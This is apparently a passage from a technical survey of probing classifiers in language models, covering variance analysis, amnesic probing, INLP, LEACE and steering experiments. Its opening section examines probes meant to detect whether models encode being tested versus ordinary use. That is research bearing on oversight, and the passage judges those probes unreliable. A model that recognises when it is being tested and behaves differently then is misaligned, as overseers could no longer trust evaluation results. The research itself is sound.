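### Dividing the variance between models and prompts

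Noël then estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the prompts and the test items. An invented example with two models and two prompt pairs illustrates this.

| | Prompt pair A | Prompt pair B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Large model | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.205 |

The two models' averages each differ from the overall average by 0.005, and the two prompts' averages each differ from it by 0.015. Together, these effects predict a score of 0.185 for the small model with pair A, but it scores 0.15. The remaining 0.035 is the interaction between model and prompt, which has the same size in all four cells. Each effect's share of the variance is proportional to its square, which gives 2% for the model, 15% for the prompt and 83% for the interaction. The large model scores higher than the small one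 with pair A and lower with pair B, so neither pair alone shows which model has the higher average.

In the real data, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Noël's calculation also includes the test items, and combines the results into a coefficient for how reliably the scores rank the models:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn))

Here σ²(m) is the variance between models, σ²(mw) is the variance from the interaction of model and prompt pair, σ²(mi) is the variance from the interaction of model and test items, and σ²(res) is the remaining variance. The number of prompt pairs is k, and the number of samples of items is n. A coefficient of 1 would mean a perfectly repeatable ranking. With one pair and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates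 that about nine pairs would raise the coefficient to the conventional 0.80 if the models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

The 0.8% figure depends on which models the study compares. The four sizes of Qwen2.5 may encode the difference between testing and normal use about equally well, in which case the model's share would be small even with an excellent probe. The share was 3.2% for six sizes of Qwen3 and 13.1% for four sizes of OLMo 2. In both families, the correlation with size was again positive for some pairs and negative for others.

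The prompts' share also depends on the study's design. Noël wrote the 36 pairs for the experiment rather than sampling them from prompts researchers use, so the results can't show how much scores vary in practice. Noël answers the objection that the prompts are unusually diverse by noting that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36. This is a weak defence, because a range of −0.99 to +0.94 would include almost any correlation.

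Choices other than the prompts also affect the scores. Noël ran 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component.

The test set also confounds testing with prompt format. Its testing prompts are multiple-choice questions and its normal prompts are real user requests, so a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUC of 0.993. When Noël randomly reversed the differences that make up an earlier study's probe, which removes any information about testing, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of that study's published scores. Noël concludes that this method can't support comparisons between models, not that models fail to represent being tested.

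### Why grammaticality transferred better

The type of probe doesn't explain why the grammaticality result held up and the testing result didn't, since Li and Kim and Noël both used differences of means. It doesn't explain the truth results either. Linear probes trained only on affirmative statements also failed on negated ones, and adding negated statements to their training data largely fixed this.

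The variety of the training data explains more. A BLiMP dataset contains about a thousand sentence pairs with different words, so most of the peculiarities of any one pair cancel out in the averages. In Noël's experiment, every task text for a given probe has the same two prompts around it, so any difference between those prompts becomes part of the direction. A single task text gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. In effect, the probe had only one example of an evaluation and one of normal use, regardless of the number of task texts.

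Another difference is that Li and Kim mainly ask whether a probe beats chance, while Noël asks whether its scores rank models in the same order each time, which is a stricter requirement. Li and Kim report that larger models have higher success rates, but they average over many combinations of training and test data, much as Noël recommends. Repeating Noël's variance analysis on their scores, with training datasets in place of prompt pairs, would show whether a single dataset could have reversed that trend.

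The properties may differ too. A rule of grammar determines whether "These dogs likes to jump" is an error, whatever the sentence is about, but a prompt can suggest a test in many ways, and a model might not represent them all alike. Directions from different prompt pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. They were still related, since 27% of the variance in direction was common to all the pairs.

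Averaging over many prompts might isolate this common part, just as equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancel t_P. To learn whether the common part is related to testing, researchers would need a test set with the format reversed, in which evaluations look like ordinary requests and real requests are multiple-choice questions. They would also need to stop scoring probes by |AUC − 0.5|. That score is the same for an AUC of 0.2 as for one of 0.8, so a probe that had only learned to recognize multiple-choice questions would appear to pass.

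## Encoded properties that the model does not use

When a probe still works after researchers change the words, prompts and correlated cues, it shows that the model's vectors contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can make the property useless during training and check whether a probe still detects it, or remove it from a trained model's vectors and check whether the output changes.

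### Training sets in which a property never varies

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The full dataset, MultiNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. To make tense useless for the task, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two similar training sets, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

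For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. An MLP probe then predicted the property from each encoder's vectors for SentEval sentences, in which the property does vary. A lexical split kept the probe from memorizing the words that carry the label. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50%.

| Encoder | Tense, ordinary | Tense, constant | Subject number, ordinary | Subject number, constant | Object number, ordinary | Object number, constant |
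| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of word vectors | 82.36 | 82.20 | 76.55 | 75.69 | 75.49 | 74.38 |
| Recurrent, average state | 82.93 | 82.79 | 79.53 | 78.81 | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.14 | 81.04 | 78.56 | 79.51 | 74.79 | 72.44 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.43 | 78.44 | 81.52 | 78.90 | 72.65 | 72.82 |

Accuracy was lower with the constant-property sets in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.8 points. A probe therefore scores almost the same whether or not the encoder could have used the property during training, so its score can't show whether the ordinary encoders use or ignore tense.

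Tense was not perfectly constant. The rules that Ravichander and colleagues used to label tense matched SentEval's labels 89.37% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense set. Verbs in subordinate clauses could also be in any tense. Even so, tracking the main verb's tense would have been of little use to the encoders.

Much of the information came from the pretrained GloVe vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging encoder on all of MultiNLI with random starting embeddings instead, probing accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.40% for tense, from 76.53% to 67.68% for subject number, and from 72.29% to 63.87% for object number. A researcher who probed only the GloVe version could easily attribute information from the GloVe vectors to inference training.

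They also combined random embeddings with the constant-property sets. Tense accuracy was 63.07%, compared with 63.75% for ordinary data of the same size. They conclude that encoders still learn properties the task doesn't require. However, the experiment has no untrained encoder as a baseline. Random vectors still identify words, such as a familiar second verb, and this could account for part of that 63%.

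### An encoder that keeps noise

Ravichander and colleagues then designed an artificial task in which they controlled exactly which information was useful. The two "sentences" are strings of the letters a and b, and the second follows from the first if both start with the same letter. They inserted a c after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer.

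A recurrent encoder learned the task perfectly from 20,000 pairs. When the c was noise, a probe on the encoder's vectors detected it with 90.3% accuracy, against 50.2% from always giving the more common label. Accuracy rose only to 91.1% when the c partly predicted the answer, and reached 100% only when the c fully predicted it.

The training objective does not penalize an encoder for keeping a property that the task does not need, as long as the encoder has room for it. Smaller encoders did keep less. When Ravichander and colleagues reduced the encoder from 600 units to 10, probing accuracy fell while task accuracy stayed about the same.

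They also tried to make the encoder discard the c. During training, they used a second classifier to detect the c and penalized the encoder when this classifier succeeded. When the c was noise, the classifier's final accuracy was 39% to 49%, no better than guessing. But a new probe trained afterwards on the same encoders scored between 94.5% and 100%. The training had stopped one particular classifier from detecting the c without removing the information from the encoder.

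### Amnesic probing

Training new encoders can't show what an existing model such as BERT uses. In Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), *Amnesic Probing*, the researchers instead removed properties from BERT's vectors and measured how well it could still predict words. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project out the directions that the probe uses, so that it can no longer tell the labels apart.
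3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

For a single direction w, this is the projection that Li and Kim used to adjust their probes, applied here to the model's vectors. If w is (1, 1) and h is (5, 1), then w·h is 6 and ‖w‖² is 2, so projecting h gives h′ = h − (6/2)w = (2, −2). The projection makes w·h′ = 0 for every vector h. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats this with new probes.

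Removing anything from a vector can harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If random removal does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether this repaired the damage.

The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, in percent. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

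| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
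| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of readable but unused information. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing this information didn't lower word accuracy. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence, because it involved removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves almost nothing whichever directions are removed.

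The effect of removing part-of-speech information also makes linguistic sense. Elazar and colleagues tested how well BERT could infer hidden words from context. The removal reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the removal, BERT often put content words where function words belonged, for example replacing "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

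Whether BERT uses a property depends on the layer. When words were hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers did lower accuracy, though only slightly for the start of a phrase. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the last layer.

### How well probe accuracy predicts the damage

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage across the six properties (absolute Spearman correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). They conclude that high probing accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

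This correlation can't establish that probing scores and damage are unrelated. With only six properties, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. It also depends on raw accuracy, which isn't comparable between properties. The probe for named entities had the highest accuracy, 93.5%, but always answering "not a name" would score 86.1%. If each probe is scored by how much it improves on always guessing the most common label, the correlation with lost word accuracy rises to 0.77. If raw probe accuracy is kept and only the damage beyond that of random removal is counted, the correlation is 0.58. The result for phrase boundaries supports the more modest conclusion that a property can be easy to read and have no effect on the output at that layer.

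### What else a projection removes

A probe doesn't always find the direction that represents the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear probe may use features correlated with the property even when the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy. Their proof applies to probes that maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the two classes to the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps separate those examples, using it widens the margin.

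Suppose each vector has two components. The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The model uses only the second, and answers yes when it is positive. The two components are correlated in the training data, so the probe for subject number learns the direction (2, 1). Projecting out this direction also changes the second component, so it can change the model's answer even though the model does not use the first.

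| Subject | Vector before | Answer before | Vector after | Answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural | (1, 0.2) | Yes | (0.12, −0.24) | No |
| Singular | (−1, 0.2) | Yes | (−0.28, 0.56) | Yes |

The model did not use subject number before the projection, but its answer now depends on subject number. A researcher who saw the answer change would wrongly conclude that the model had already been using subject number. Removing random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random directions are unlikely to align so closely with the feature that the model does use.

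Kumar and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on data in which a property was constant, so they knew the classifiers did not use it. One of their tasks was to decide whether two MultiNLI sentences contradict each other. Contradictions often contain negation words like "never", so they trained the classifier on data in which the presence of such words did not vary. They then used INLP to remove information about negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the false conclusion that the classifier relied on negation.

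These drops came after many rounds of projection, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can destroy all the information in a vector. Stopping early wasn't safe either, because on an artificial dataset the classifier depended more on the unwanted property when accuracy first dropped than it had before the removal.

INLP can also remove too little, because it targets only linear information and later layers can make a property readable again. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

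### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues developed a more precise method in *LEACE* (2023). They prove that a linear probe can't do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. A linear probe's average output for a label equals its output for that label's average vector, so if all labels have the same average vector, they also have the same average output. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, giving every example that average output never increases the average loss.

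LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from the original vector. No other affine edit, meaning a linear map plus a constant, achieves the same guarantee with a smaller average squared change. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

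Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the amnesic probing experiments. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average vector and the average for all other labels. BERT's word accuracy was 94.1% before anything was removed. Each cell of the table gives its accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

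| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so this method gave no evidence that BERT used either of them. With the other two methods, targeted removal always did more damage. The conclusion that BERT uses these properties therefore still holds, but the effects are much smaller than in the original study. Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowered performance by 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

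The guarantee covers linear probes, but the layers that receive the vectors are nonlinear. In the earlier example, where a noun is plural exactly when two numbers have the same sign, singular and plural nouns have the same average vector. LEACE therefore leaves the vectors unchanged, and a later layer can still distinguish plural nouns from singular ones.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes two further gaps in the guarantee. The guarantee applies to the data as a whole, so a linear probe may still detect the property within a subgroup. For instance, plural might shift nouns and verbs in opposite directions, leaving the overall averages equal. A linear score can also rank examples better than chance. If four plural nouns score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four singular nouns all score 0, both groups average 0, but the plural noun scores higher in three quarters of the plural-singular pairs.

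### Vectors that the model never produces

Even a precise edit can create a vector unlike any that the model normally computes, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information before every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no effect. In Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57. Predicting tokens only from their frequency would give a loss of 2.66. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as this baseline, so the erasure probably disrupted much more.

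Removing random directions is only a partial control, because it can change the vector much less than removing the same number of tested directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) instead matched the size of the change. It added a direction that separates English from Chinese to the vectors of a model that was answering in English. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, this made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size, so size alone did not cause the switch.

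Larger changes did reduce Qwen's accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions. It normally got 92.0% right. With a moderate change, it reasoned in Chinese 98% of the time and got 80.5% right. With a strong change, it always wrote in Chinese and never gave a valid answer.

Another way to limit the problem is to use values from real sentences. To test a feature for grammatical number, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, swapped its values between "the dog that the woman sees" and "the dogs that the woman sees". Each value on its own is then normal for the model, though its combination with the rest of the vector may not be.

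### Probing and intervention on the same property

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) compared tense with aspect, which distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. The researchers then added a direction for the desired tense or aspect while the models wrote a sentence. They counted an attempt as successful if the output had the desired form and wasn't broken or repetitive.

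| Model | Probe, tense | Probe, aspect | Successful changes, tense | Successful changes, aspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.98 | 94% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.0 | 0.98 | 96% | 51% |

Both methods indicate that the models represent the two properties in a form that can affect the output. Probes read the properties almost equally well, but tense was much easier to change. When the models had to repeat or transform a given sentence, the success rate fell to between 18% and 73%. Klerings and colleagues report the best layer and strength for each case. They also used their probes to judge the outputs, so errors in the probes could affect both sets of results.

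Changing an output by adding a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that reliably made plural verbs more likely when they set it to a high value. They also checked its values without this intervention in sentences like "The dogs that the cat sees", where the next verb has to agree with "dogs". The feature matched the grammatical number of "cat" instead. They conclude that the model doesn't use it for this kind of agreement.

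They also found features that differed between singular and plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. For other features, the results of reading and intervention agreed. Replacing the value of one plural feature on the subject noun strongly changed the model's choice of verb, and removing the plural worked better than adding it. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small transformers that learned to close nested brackets such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could predict how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing this information did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket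 to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random attention link.

The nesting information may still be useful to the model, since Sharma and colleagues found that depth and distance help determine where it directs its attention. Removing them from the main vectors had not revealed this role, so a null result applies only to the place where the researchers intervened.

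They repeated part of the experiment on subject–verb agreement, with up to three nouns between subject and verb. Probes predicted the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, and blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced the model's accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. Here, the two methods identify the same property, but blocking attention cuts off everything the subject could contribute, so it doesn't show that the model uses the particular direction the probe found.

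The same mismatch occurs outside grammar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that distinguishes true from false statements, and separates features that affect both the probe and the model from those that affect only the probe. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, vectors for the objects contained the count but no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing these vectors with ones from another image changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

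### Does unused information count as represented?

A probe can find the c from the artificial strings in the encoder's vectors, although the c has no role in the task. Similarly, tree rings contain information about a tree's age that the tree doesn't use. Whether the encoder "represents" the c depends on whether the word means only that the vectors contain the information, or also that the network uses it.

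Solinsky and Pakhomov take the stricter view that a feature gets its meaning from its place in the causal chain between the prompt and the output. One advantage of this view is that it explains how a representation can be wrong. If a plural feature appears on a singular noun and the model then writes a plural verb, the model has made a mistake about number. If nothing depends on the feature, it is harder to say what the mistake would be.

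Under the stricter view, the answer also depends on the task and the layer. BERT's last layer contains phrase boundaries that don't affect word prediction there, but earlier layers seem to use them. Information that is useless for one task can also be useful for another. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* accepts probing as a way to learn what information a later system could use from a set of vectors, however that information got there. An encoder trained only on past-tense sentences gains almost nothing in training from distinguishing past from present, but a classifier built on its vectors could still learn to do so.
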